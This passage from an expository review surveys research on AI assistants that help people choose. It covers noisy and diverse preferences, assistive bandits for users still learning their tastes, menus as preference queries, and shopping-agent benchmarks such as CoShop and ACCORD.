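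Requiring uplift usually lowers total welfare. In one simulation with six items, people agreed on the bottom three but could differ on the top three. The items' values, from best to worst, were 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. When about nine people in ten shared one ranking, the largest gap was between a welfare of 0.989 without the requirement and 0.954 with it. That 3.5% loss seems small for ensuring that the assistant harms no type of user, but the results include only totals, so they don't show how much the smaller groups gained.

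A similar conflict arises when developers decide whose preferences to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford human answers to only some comparisons and has an AI model guess the rest, less accurately for some people than for others. They prove that spending the budget to maximise average accuracy can leave one group's preferences badly represented, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's requirements. Giving that group's answers more weight can fix this.

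The method also gives priority to people whose preferences the AI guesses currently represent worst. In tests on simulated personas, the developer obtained human answers for 20% of the comparisons, favouring a chosen group and the worst-represented people. This closed 75–86% of the average gap in predictive performance between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true answers.

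### The sushi study

Song and colleagues also tried their model on about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They used five of the ten kinds in the data and had a noiseless assistant show three of those five to everyone. Tastes varied widely. The most common of the 120 possible rankings belonged to only 126 people, and the 33 most common together covered half the group.

One study compared three assistants. The first maximised total welfare, the second maximised the number of people who benefited, and the third used the most common ranking. For most levels of accuracy, the first benefited far fewer people than the other two. The third did fairly well on both measures, even though only 2.5% of people held that ranking.

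As people's choices became more accurate beyond a certain point, fewer people benefited from any of the assistants. Someone who never makes mistakes already gets her favourite, so a shorter menu can't help her, and it hurts her if it leaves her favourite out.

Song and colleagues took real people's sushi rankings, assumed they contained no errors, and then added simulated mistakes using Mallows noise. They had no data on how much people liked each kind of sushi, so they gave a person's favourite 4 points, her second favourite 3, and so on down to 0. This even spacing means that the second-best item is never far behind the best. The study is therefore informative about the conflict between total welfare and uplift, but it provides little evidence on whether misaligned rankings help people who order sushi.

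### Noisy people or different people?

They had to make up the noise because the data record only one ranking per person. Suppose a restaurant asks 1,000 diners once whether they prefer tuna or egg, and 700 say tuna. Perhaps all 1,000 prefer tuna but give the wrong answer 30% of the time. Or perhaps 700 prefer tuna, 300 prefer egg, and nobody makes mistakes. The data look the same in both cases.

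The restaurant should offer different menus in the two cases. If everyone prefers tuna, it can serve only tuna and everyone gets her favourite. If 300 people really prefer egg, none of them gets her favourite from a tuna-only menu. Asking each diner again would show which case is true, because a diner's two answers would differ 42% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

Full rankings contain more information than a single choice, and statisticians can fit several Mallows groups to them. But this separates noise from taste only by assuming that people's errors follow the Mallows model. Without that assumption, a population with enough types of people could produce any set of rankings exactly, even if nobody made mistakes.

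Song and colleagues know of no preference dataset that cleanly shows both noise and differences in taste. The repeated lottery and kidney choices seem to come close, since many people answered the same questions several times. But those questions compare pairs of invented options, and a service that recommends restaurants or films would need similar data on its actual options.

### What happens when developers pool comparisons

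Chatbot developers face the same problem when they pool comparisons from many users. The standard method fits one utility function to all the answers, as if they came from a single noisy person. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when users differ.

In a version of their example, 70% of users value answer A one point more than answer B, and 30% value it ten points less. On average, A is 2.3 points worse. The first group chooses A only 73.1% of the time, because its preference is weak, and the second group almost never does. A still wins 51.2% of the comparisons, so the standard method ranks it first. If the minority disliked A more, the ranking would not change, because they already choose B nearly every time.

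Aouad and colleagues work out the bias exactly for utilities that are linear in the answers' features, when the differences between answers follow a Gaussian distribution. The standard method then recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, up to scale. If p is the probability that a user picks the first answer in a pair, her weight is the average over pairs of

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 for a user whose choice is a coin toss and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure, so unsure users count far more than sure ones.

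Their alternative, the sign estimator, checks only whether the model predicts the winner of each comparison and ignores how confident the prediction is. They prove that, with enough data, it ranks answers by their average utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In that case, the answer with the higher average utility also wins most comparisons. Tastes in the 70/30 example are not symmetric, and the sign estimator would make the same mistake there because A still wins a majority.

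Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, rather than real users, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility from 63° to 41°. The share of comparisons where the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from 12% to 8% according to the paper's abstract, or from about 13% to under 8% in its main text. The personas' tastes didn't meet the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it.

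The sign estimator also doesn't separate noise from taste. In its model, every user has the same amount of noise, so a user who chooses consistently must have strong preferences. But she may have weak preferences and be good at telling the answers apart, and a user with strong preferences may choose inconsistently because she was tired. Giving more weight to consistent users is fair only if they are consistent because they care more.

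### Assumptions still to be tested

Song and colleagues assume that a first choice is worth the same to everyone, a second choice is worth the same to everyone, and so on. But people differ in how picky they are. If one diner would enjoy any of three dishes and another can eat only one, a restaurant with room for one dish should probably serve the dish the second diner can eat. The model treats serving either diner's favourite as equally valuable.

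The model also assumes that people ignore the order in which the assistant displays the menu. If they anchor on that order, a misaligned ranking could lose its benefit. Under the complete anchoring that Donahue and colleagues studied, the person's true ranking no longer affects her choice, so the aligned assistant and the one with the reversed tail both give 55.2% in the three-item example.

Song and colleagues assume that the share of each type in a population is known when they find the best assistant for it. A real service has to learn these shares, usually from people's final picks. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove that even a single fixed ranking is harder to learn from final picks than from full noisy rankings, and that the difficulty depends on how rarely the least-picked item is chosen. In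 a Mallows model with five items and φ = 1, the worst item comes first in only 1.2% of draws and the second-worst in 3.2%. To reverse the lower part of a ranking, an assistant needs the order of these rarely picked items.

No experiment has yet tested the central claim on people. The nearest evidence concerns a different gap, between what people prefer and what helps them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, by Balepur, Shu and colleagues, had 126 users answer 300 multi-step questions with plans written by language models, and recorded which plans they preferred and how well they did with them. It concludes that aligning models with users' preferences does not align them with what helps users. This supports judging an assistant by its results, but the study didn't vary which options appeared together.

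Researchers could test this directly by first having people choose repeatedly among a few snacks or songs, to estimate how each person ranks them and how noisy her choices are. Weeks later, they could randomly give each person either her two highest-ranked options or her highest and lowest, and count how often she picks her favorite. They would also need to ask how satisfied people were with each menu, because someone who keeps seeing one good option next to a bad one may stop trusting the assistant.

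## How can an assistant help someone who is still learning what they like?

Someone who has never eaten sushi can't rank five kinds of it, and asking her more carefully won't help. She has to try some. An assistant that influences what she tries can help her find her favourite sooner, but it can also stop her from ever finding it. The outcome depends largely on whether the assistant accounts for her still learning.

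### Bandits and regret

The usual mathematical model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each option is an arm that gives a random reward. The player picks one arm per round and wants the largest total reward. If she always picks the arm that looks best so far, she may miss a better one, but whenever she tries another arm, she may get a smaller reward.

Regret is the reward she loses by not playing the best arm every time. If μ* is the best arm's average reward, μ_k is arm k's, and T_k is the number of times she has played arm k, then

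regret = sum over k of (μ* − μ_k) × T_k

Suppose one desk arrangement gives her a good day 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. If she uses the second arrangement for ten days, she has on average three fewer good days than she would have had with the first, so her regret is 3. For any strategy, there are bandit problems on which expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

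### Someone else decides what gets tried

In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the person proposes an option in each round, based on what she has tried and how it went. The assistant then decides which option she gets. She experiences the result, but the assistant sees only her proposals and its own decisions.

For a person who already knows her tastes and only slips now and then, the assistant can simply follow her most frequent proposal. If f* is the share of rounds in which she proposes the best option, and f_i the share for option i, the expected regret never exceeds

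sum over the other options of (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²

With two options, someone who proposes the better one 80% of the time loses at most the equivalent of five rounds with the worse one, however long she uses the assistant. If she proposes it only 60% of the time, the limit is about 50 rounds. In both cases her regret stops growing, which no learner could be sure of alone.

The same rule can trap someone who is still learning in a worse choice. Suppose her old desk arrangement is always worth 0.5 a day, and a new one gives a good day (worth 1) 80% of the time and a bad day (worth 0) otherwise. She always proposes whichever has had the better average so far. One time in five, her first day with the new arrangement is bad, so she proposes going back to the old one. If the assistant breaks early ties in favour of her latest proposal, it will go along with this, and she will lose an average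 of 0.3 a day from then on.

She could have got stuck without an assistant too. But if she sometimes experiments, the assistant makes things worse, because it treats each experiment as a mistake and gives her the old arrangement instead.

Chan and colleagues show that scheduled exploration solves this problem. The assistant has the person try every option repeatedly, but less and less often. In all other rounds, it chooses the option she has proposed most often. If she proposes the option with the best average reward so far more often than any other, her average regret per round falls toward zero. For example, the assistant could try each of four options once in the first 4 days, once in the next 8, once in the next 16, and so on. Scheduled trials would then take up 32 of the first 1,020 days, or about 3%.

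The schedule makes up for her lack of experimenting, and following her most frequent proposal filters out her slips. However, the theorem guarantees only that she ends up with the best option eventually, and she may have many bad days first. It also assumes that she keeps a fair average, which she might not do if she remembers one awful day much better than ten good ones.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

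Some people follow a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. They repeat an option after a good result and switch to another at random after a bad one. This is a poor way to learn because a single bad result makes them leave even the best option. If two options succeed 80% and 50% of the time, someone who follows this rule chooses the worse one about 29% of the time, and more experience doesn't reduce that share.

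But her next proposal reveals exactly how the last trial went. In this example there are three arrangements, and the assistant sometimes overrules her.

| Day | She proposes | Assistant tries | Result | Her next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Bad | C, so she has switched |
| 2 | C | B | Good | B, so she has stayed |
| 3 | B | C | Bad | A, so she has switched |
| 4 | A | B | Good | B, so she has stayed |

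The assistant can't see the "Result" column, but it can infer the results from the last column. By day 5 it has inferred that B succeeded twice and that A and C each failed once. Counting her five proposals would instead tie A and B at two each, because the count would include her day 4 proposal of A, which she made only to get away from C.

Since the assistant knows every result, it can use any bandit strategy, including the best one. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as an ideal learner working alone. The proof assumes that each result is either good or bad and that the assistant knows which rule she follows. She would be just as helpful if she proposed one fixed option after every good day and another after every bad one, because she is in effect reporting how her day went. She could do that more easily in words, if the assistant can understand them.

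Another result limits how well the pair can do if she communicates less. For the assistant to choose wrongly among N options at most a fraction f of the time, her proposals must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂(N) − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With 1,024 options and a 5% error rate, that is 8.5 bits. Each proposal under win-stay-lose-shift carries at most one bit, so the assistant needs at least nine proposals, and in practice far more because results are noisy.

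### What happens if the assistant assumes the wrong rule

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They trained a separate neural network to assist each of several kinds of simulated person, then paired each network with the other kinds too. Simulated people using win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5 when helped by the network trained for that strategy, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone.

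The table shows how many good results the assistant added or removed over the 50 rounds. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The upper credible limit rule favours options whose value is still uncertain. The Gittins index is close to an ideal strategy.

| How the person really chooses | Assistant assumes the right rule | Assumes she usually picks the best so far | Assumes she already knows her tastes |
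|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Already knows, but slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

Treating a learner as someone with settled tastes usually left her worse off than giving her no help. Treating someone with settled tastes as a learner did much less harm, and an assistant that expected her to pick the best option so far still helped slightly. So an assistant that can't tell whether someone is still learning should probably assume that she is. The model of learning matters, though, because a person who already knew her tastes got 3.09 fewer good results with an assistant trained on the Gittins index.

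People whose proposals depended more predictably on their experience were generally easier to help. Thompson sampling involves a lot of chance, which may be why even the right assistant added little.

In another version, the assistant chose in each round whether to act or let the person act. It learned to first try the options evenly so that she got to know them, then watch what she chose, and finally settle on her apparent favourite.

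These tests used short computer programs in place of people. Nobody knows which of these rules a real person trying desk arrangements would follow most closely, and the table shows that the results depend heavily on the rule.

### Later models of a learning user

Some recent work makes the usual assumption that people know their preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows those preferences to change between rounds, and the assistant sees the reward that it and the person both receive. Other researchers have kept the user who is still learning her preferences but changed what she can do.

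*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who can refuse recommendations while she is still learning what she likes. She accepts a recommendation unless her experience makes her confident that something else is better. The system therefore learns little from an acceptance, because she may just be curious, and much more from a refusal. It can still find her best option, but the number of recommendations it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of error. If the system could observe her rewards, the number would grow only with log(1/δ).

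For five options and a standard type of user, the first phase of their algorithm collects 200 acceptances at δ = 5% but 2,000 at δ = 0.5%. The system relies on the user's judgement, so its confidence can't exceed hers, and she needs a lot of experience before a run of bad luck is unlikely to make her reject the best option. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) instead has her choose between two recommendations, with a bonus for kinds of item she has tried less.

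*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn but can't intervene. If her average regret falls to zero, the observer can find her best option by assuming it is her most recent choice. But the observer may never learn how much she values the other options, since she may stop trying them. If she keeps choosing worse options now and then, with a probability that depends on their value, the observer can estimate those values from how often she picks each one. An assistant needs this information to offer her a menu, so her occasional worse choices can help it.

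Refusals can be useful too. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to something like a design or a piece of code. Large changes are hard to evaluate, so the user accepts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × g(distance))))

where κ is how decisively she responds, g turns the size of a change into the effort of evaluating it, and ρ is how much that effort puts her off. The assistant wants to learn ρ. In the paper's example, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals the distance, and g is the distance squared. She accepts a change of size 2 half the time and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time, but her answer to the larger one carries three times as much information about ρ. An assistant that only sought acceptance would never ask. In this model a refusal leaves her work as it was, so asking costs her little more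 than time. Zhu and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations.

How quickly a person learns what she likes also depends on which things she tries together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who learns her tastes by comparing how much she enjoyed different bundles. Suppose a listener expects to get 6 units of enjoyment from jazz and 4 from folk, but actually gets 4 from jazz and 6 from folk. A playlist with equal amounts of both gives her the total of 10 that she expected, so she learns nothing. Jazz alone gives her 4 instead of 6, and she starts to correct her mistake. Della Lena and colleagues show that she learns fastest when goods are offered separately, and that bundles built around what is already popular slow her learning. A company that profits from her mistake has a reason to keep selling her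 the mixed playlist.

### What people expect before they try something

People have expectations about films they haven't seen, formed from trailers, reviews and friends, whereas the learner in a bandit usually starts with no idea which option is best. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) collects these expectations from members of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. In a row on the site's homepage, members reported how they thought they would rate films they hadn't seen, and how sure they were. They were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. This suggests that people left to themselves tend to avoid the films they would learn most from.

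*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these guesses with the ratings members later gave. Across 551 guesses by 277 members, the correlation with the later rating was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders trained for the study. Adding the guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared prediction error by 26%. The trained recommenders were about as good as the members at ranking one person's films, and they did at least as well on old films with many ratings.

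These results seem to favour asking people before experimenting on them. But members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and their guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about the film in question. Only about 2% of the guesses led to a rating that the study could use, and people mostly watch films they expect to like. So the data provide little evidence about films a member would never have chosen, which are the ones an exploring assistant might recommend.

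A member might also rate a film to match her earlier guess. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members had rated long before but now said they hadn't seen. The guesses correlated with the old ratings at 0.67, so matching can't explain the whole result, although some members may have half remembered the film.

Information from an assistant can sometimes spare people from having to try something to find out whether they like it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) report a six-month experiment with over 1,000 MovieLens users. They took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the control group. Asking users about a film raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, while making it eligible for recommendation raised it by 1.8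 points. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction.

A prediction helps only if it is accurate. In Chen and colleagues' later data, the site's predictions were half a star too high on average and much less accurate than the members' own guesses. The two studies used different films and periods, so this doesn't show that the recommendations misled anyone. But an assistant can make people more confident without making them better informed.

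### When trying something changes the taste

So far, the person's tastes have stayed the same while she discovered them. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model someone whose tastes depend on what she has already chosen. A recommender shows her a menu of k items. If v records the share of her past choices that went to each item, she picks item i with probability

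f_i(v) / (sum of f_j(v) over the items j on the menu)

Suppose a service always offers jazz and folk, and the score f for each is 0.1 + 0.9 × (its past share)². A listener who has chosen jazz 80% of the time has an 83% chance of choosing it next. In the long run she will choose one genre about 87% of the time, and her early picks largely determine which. Agarwal and Brown call such a path a "rabbit hole".

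Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can always keep up with the best fixed way of choosing menus, because a recommender can't always undo its early choices. They instead compare their algorithm with mixes of items that the recommender could produce with some choice of menus, whatever the person had chosen before. Against those mixes that are sufficiently varied, regret (the total shortfall) grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. The recommender can nearly always produce very varied mixes, which gives it a reason of its own to keep the person's choices varied.

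In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2023) let the user's memory fade over time. If her liking for an item also grows roughly in proportion to how familiar it is, the recommender can earn nearly as much reward as it would from almost any mix of items, including mixes dominated by one item. This is worrying because the reward in both papers belongs to the recommender and could be advertising revenue. Neither model includes a true ranking of the items for her, so we can't tell from either one whether she is better off.

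Scheduled exploration helps a listener discover a taste for jazz that she already has, but if she is still acquiring the taste, the schedule partly determines what she will like.

### Who pays for the bad trials

In the assistive bandit, only the person has the bad days. A trial is worth it for her only if she will benefit for long enough. Suppose a new desk arrangement has a 10% chance of being better by 0.2 good days per day, trying it loses her 0.3 of a good day, and one trial is enough to tell whether it is better. The trial is worth it only if she will use the desk for more than 15 days afterward. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between serving what a person knows now and giving her chances to learn. That trade-off depends on how patient she is and how well she learns.

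When a service pools what it learns from its users, one person's bad trial may benefit someone else. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) studies a recommender that learns only when users depart from its advice. Once it is moderately accurate, most users follow it blindly, and it almost stops learning. One remedy gives early users worse results so that later ones get better advice. Another adds a third possible message to the two that recommend an option, which keeps the total loss bounded however many users there are. The second seems fairer because it doesn't single out early users to bear the loss for everyone else.

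People also differ in how much exploration they can put up with. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) analysed data from MovieLens and the music service Last.fm and found that the benefits of exploration often level off or reverse, at different points for different users. A service that explores equally with everyone will therefore serve some users worse than others.

*Exploration on Demand* (2025) uses language models, not users, to compare recommendations with exploration switched on and off. With short user histories, the version without exploration won 52% to 62% of comparisons. With longer histories, the exploratory version won 61% to 73%. If real users agree, exploration will be least popular with new users, who probably have the most to learn from it. Many of them would then stay with whatever they tried first if exploration were off by default.

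Chan and colleagues' assistant sometimes gives the person something other than what she proposed, without asking her first. In the model, she keeps making proposals anyway, but a real person might stop using the assistant. Yao and colleagues let her refuse each trial, which respects her wishes but slows learning, and she may refuse something she would have come to love.

She could instead agree in advance to a limited number of experiments, such as one recommendation in ten. The assistant would label each one, so if a suggestion was bad, she would know it was a test and not the assistant's best guess. She could raise the limit for songs, where a bad trial wastes three minutes of her time, and set it to zero for holidays. This doesn't settle whether an assistant may ever overrule her without such an agreement, but the question would arise less often.

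## Should an assistant learn from choices, instructions or conversation?

Armstrong's *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* shows how asking people what they want can go wrong. In its example, an AI asks someone what she really wants, and she says money. The AI asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If the AI assumes she already knows her goals, it will treat this answer as confirmed and try to make her as rich as possible, whatever else she loses.

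Armstrong's alternative assumption is that people have many partial pictures of the world, with clear preferences within each one, and that what they say they want is a simplification. An AI that assumed this would describe situations in which having money doesn't bring the things people associate with it. For example, it could ask a person how she would feel about being rich if she couldn't buy anything and everyone despised her. Armstrong accepts that this approach might also fail, and that the simpler assumption is harmless in many circumstances.

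Asking the user whether she was sure didn't help, because it only invited her to repeat her first answer. An assistant could learn more by looking at her past choices, getting fuller instructions, or showing her specific options and explaining how they differ.

### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI predicts people better from their past choices or from instructions they write for it. The 267 subjects, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices while writing it. Later they chose from 13 new but similar pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices. The AI's predictions could determine a subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to write useful prompts.

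| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices beat prompts by three percentage points, which is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question in 13. Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder questions. Neither improved much on the 65% the AI achieved without knowing anything about the person. The AI doesn't seem to have wasted the choice data, though, because a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75%.

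Ellis and Huang think the prompts did worse mainly because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices themselves. They were over six times as long as people's and used "expected" and "value" much more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but GPT got only 71% with its own prompts, compared with 74% with Claude's. So some AIs can write better instructions than people do, but not all of them do.

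A well-written instruction can still fail if the assistant misreads it. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets a paper from a political science journal.

Prompts did worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, yet prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The theory rules this out, because the chances in the second pair are those in the first divided by four. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such departures per person. Among people with none, choices and prompts did about equally well. Each departure lowered the accuracy of prompts by 4.1 points and that of choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated tastes, which are harder to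 describe. Some of them may have chosen carelessly, though that wouldn't obviously explain why accuracy fell more for prompts than for choices.

#### Do people know which method suits them?

Each subject also decided whether the AI should use their choices or their prompt for a further set of predictions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the method that did better for them, which isn't significantly more than chance. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often don't know which method works better for them.

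This may be a little unfair to the subjects. The two methods disagreed on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three per person, so one or two lucky predictions could decide which did better. If choices had the same slight advantage for everybody, we would expect luck to make choices look better for about 47% of people and prompts for 31%, with 22% tied. Ellis and Huang found 46%, 28% and 27%. Many subjects may therefore have had no consistently better method to recognise, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two.

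It is hard to judge how good 74% is, because the study's main text doesn't report how well people could predict their own later choices, or how often they would give the same answer to an identical question. Subjects only guessed how many questions each AI would get right. On the hard questions, the AI got 69% right when it learned from choices. Four of the five hard questions in the first part came from Agranov and Ortoleva, in whose study students often contradicted themselves on these questions. As with film ratings, such inconsistency limits how accurate any method can be.

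### A menu as a question

When a person picks from a menu of options, the assistant learns something about her tastes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that the same menu can often work equally well for giving her something good now and for learning what she likes.

The value of a menu as a recommendation is the expected utility of the person's pick. This is the sum over the items x on the menu of

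P(she picks x) × (average value of x to her, given that she picks it)

If the assistant uses the menu only as a question, it sees her pick and can then recommend anything in its catalogue. The value of the menu as a question is therefore the sum over the same items of

P(she picks x) × (average value to her of the best recommendation, given that she picks x)

This can't be lower than the menu's value as a recommendation, because the assistant could always just give her the item she picked.

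Suppose a shop sells three laptops. A customer is either a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a traveller, who cares only about battery life, and the assistant considers these equally likely.

| Laptop | Value to an editor | Value to a traveller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long-lasting | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the assistant can recommend only one laptop, it should recommend the balanced one, but if it can show two, it should leave the balanced one out.

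| Menu | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and balanced | 8 | 10 |
| Balanced and long-lasting | 8 | 10 |
| Fast and long-lasting | 10 | 10 |

Her choice from any of the three menus reveals which kind of customer she is, but only the last menu contains the best laptop for each kind. An assistant that showed the two laptops with the highest averages would include the balanced one and get 8.

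The best menu is always also the best question. When the assistant uses a menu as a question, the items it would recommend after each possible answer can form a new menu. For example, if it asks a customer to choose between the fast and balanced laptops, it would recommend the fast one if she picked that and the long-lasting one if she picked the balanced one. The new menu is therefore the fast and long-lasting laptops. If the customer makes no mistakes, choosing from the new menu is at least as good for her as answering the question and letting the assistant choose. So no question can be worth more than the best menu.

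#### When the person makes mistakes

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the full theory, including for people who choose with some noise. If each wrong item has the same fixed chance of being picked, the best menu is still the best question, as long as the assistant may also show fewer items. If the laptop customer picks the wrong laptop 10% of the time, the menu of fast and long-lasting laptops is worth 9 both as a recommendation and as a question. At 40%, it is worth 6, the same as the balanced laptop alone. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the assistant should recommend only the balanced one.

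In the Plackett–Luce model, where mistakes are more likely between items of similar value, the best menu and the best question can differ. But the best menu's value as a recommendation falls short of the best question's value by at most 0.28β for two items, 0.46β for three and 0.72β for five, where β is the size of the person's errors. A gap of 0.28β is small, since a person choosing between two items that far apart would pick the worse one 43% of the time. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with a very noisy person in which the best pair to recommend differs from the best pair to ask about. Even the best question in that example improves the assistant's recommendation by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would hardly be worth asking.

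These results are for an assistant that plans only one question ahead. One that plans a series might start with a different question. The results also concern menus of items, not questions about features. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) compares two ways of scoring questions about features. One measures how much the answer would reveal about the person, and the other measures how much it would improve the recommendation. If all the laptops are grey, asking a customer for her favourite colour could score well on the first measure but would score zero on the second.

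The laptop customer also has to know what she cares about. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct preferences while deciding, but think assistants still need methods for finding out what those preferences are. If a customer doesn't know that laptops differ in battery life, her choice from a menu can't show whether she cares about it unless the assistant tells her about the difference.

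### Shoppers who don't yet know what matters

Someone buying her first hiking boots can tell an assistant her size and budget, but she can't say what lug depth she wants if she has never heard of it. Lug depth is the depth of the tread, and it affects where she can walk safely. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces CoShop, a test of how well AI agents help shoppers like her.

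The simulated shoppers follow a model called CoPref. Each has a target item, taken from a real customer's purchase or rating history, and wants every feature to match that item's. But she starts out aware of only a few features, and becomes aware of another when the agent takes the right kind of action.

| Kind of feature | Example | What makes her aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
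| Experience | Whether a film builds up slowly | An example |
| Credence | One technical fabric rather than another | An explanation |

The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the features she is aware of, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

Saracay and colleagues tested five models on clothes, films and books. The best scores were 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them by talking to her. Shoppers who could answer any question were much easier to help. GPT-5.2 succeeded with 57.0% of them, compared with 27.7% of shoppers who needed examples and explanations as well as questions.

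The agents asked many questions but rarely explained anything, so shoppers stayed unaware of their credence features. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. It also used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said, much like the AI in Armstrong's example. Agents often showed examples but described only the features the shopper already knew about. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed products that didn't exist in 47% of its conversations.

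Even when the target was among the five recommendations, shoppers often missed it. GPT-5.2 included it for 65% of clothes shoppers, but only 56% picked it. Some reports left out or misdescribed important features, and some shoppers didn't yet know enough to tell similar items apart. When Saracay and colleagues gave the shoppers complete descriptions and full knowledge of their preferences, the shoppers' choices were better than the agents' top recommendations. This supports letting shoppers make the final choice, provided they know what to look for.

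Saracay and colleagues replaced the item descriptions in GPT-4.1 mini's conversations with complete lists of features. The simulated shoppers then became aware of 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. These shoppers noticed every feature listed, but a real shopper might not read such a long list.

#### How realistic are the shoppers?

Saracay and colleagues tested the model with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of the ten features. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. These results show that people often want more than a question. They are weaker evidence that people had formed real preferences, because any written answer counted as a preference and some people might have answered if simply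 asked again.

In the benchmark, a program used each customer's history to sort the features, rather than asking her. A feature she had picked unusually often counted as a search feature, and one she had picked unusually rarely counted as a credence feature. Some results are strange. Every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can say which author she wants, and every clothes shopper has to see an example before she knows whether she wants something waterproof. Another program judged which features the agent's questions referred to and was right only 74% of the time, so some useful questions may have had no effect.

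The target item fixes all these preferences in advance, although the paper describes them as constructed, so the simulated shopper only discovers what she already prefers. No example can make her want a different boot. The test therefore rewards an agent for teaching her but can't detect whether it would push a real shopper towards something she would later regret. The simulated shopper also never forgets or changes a preference, and Saracay and colleagues point out that such simplifications make her easier to help than a real person.

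### Preferences that come up along the way

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and booking trips, with simulated users who have four kinds of preference. They state some only when asked, and are flexible about others. Some are impossible to satisfy, so the agent has to tell the user and find out what she would accept instead. The last kind comes up only when the agent mentions a relevant fact. For example, a traveller may not realise she needs checked luggage until the agent shows her a flight that includes it. The table gives the average scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means it fully satisfied that kind of preference.

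| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Stated only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible at first | 0.82 | 0.61 |
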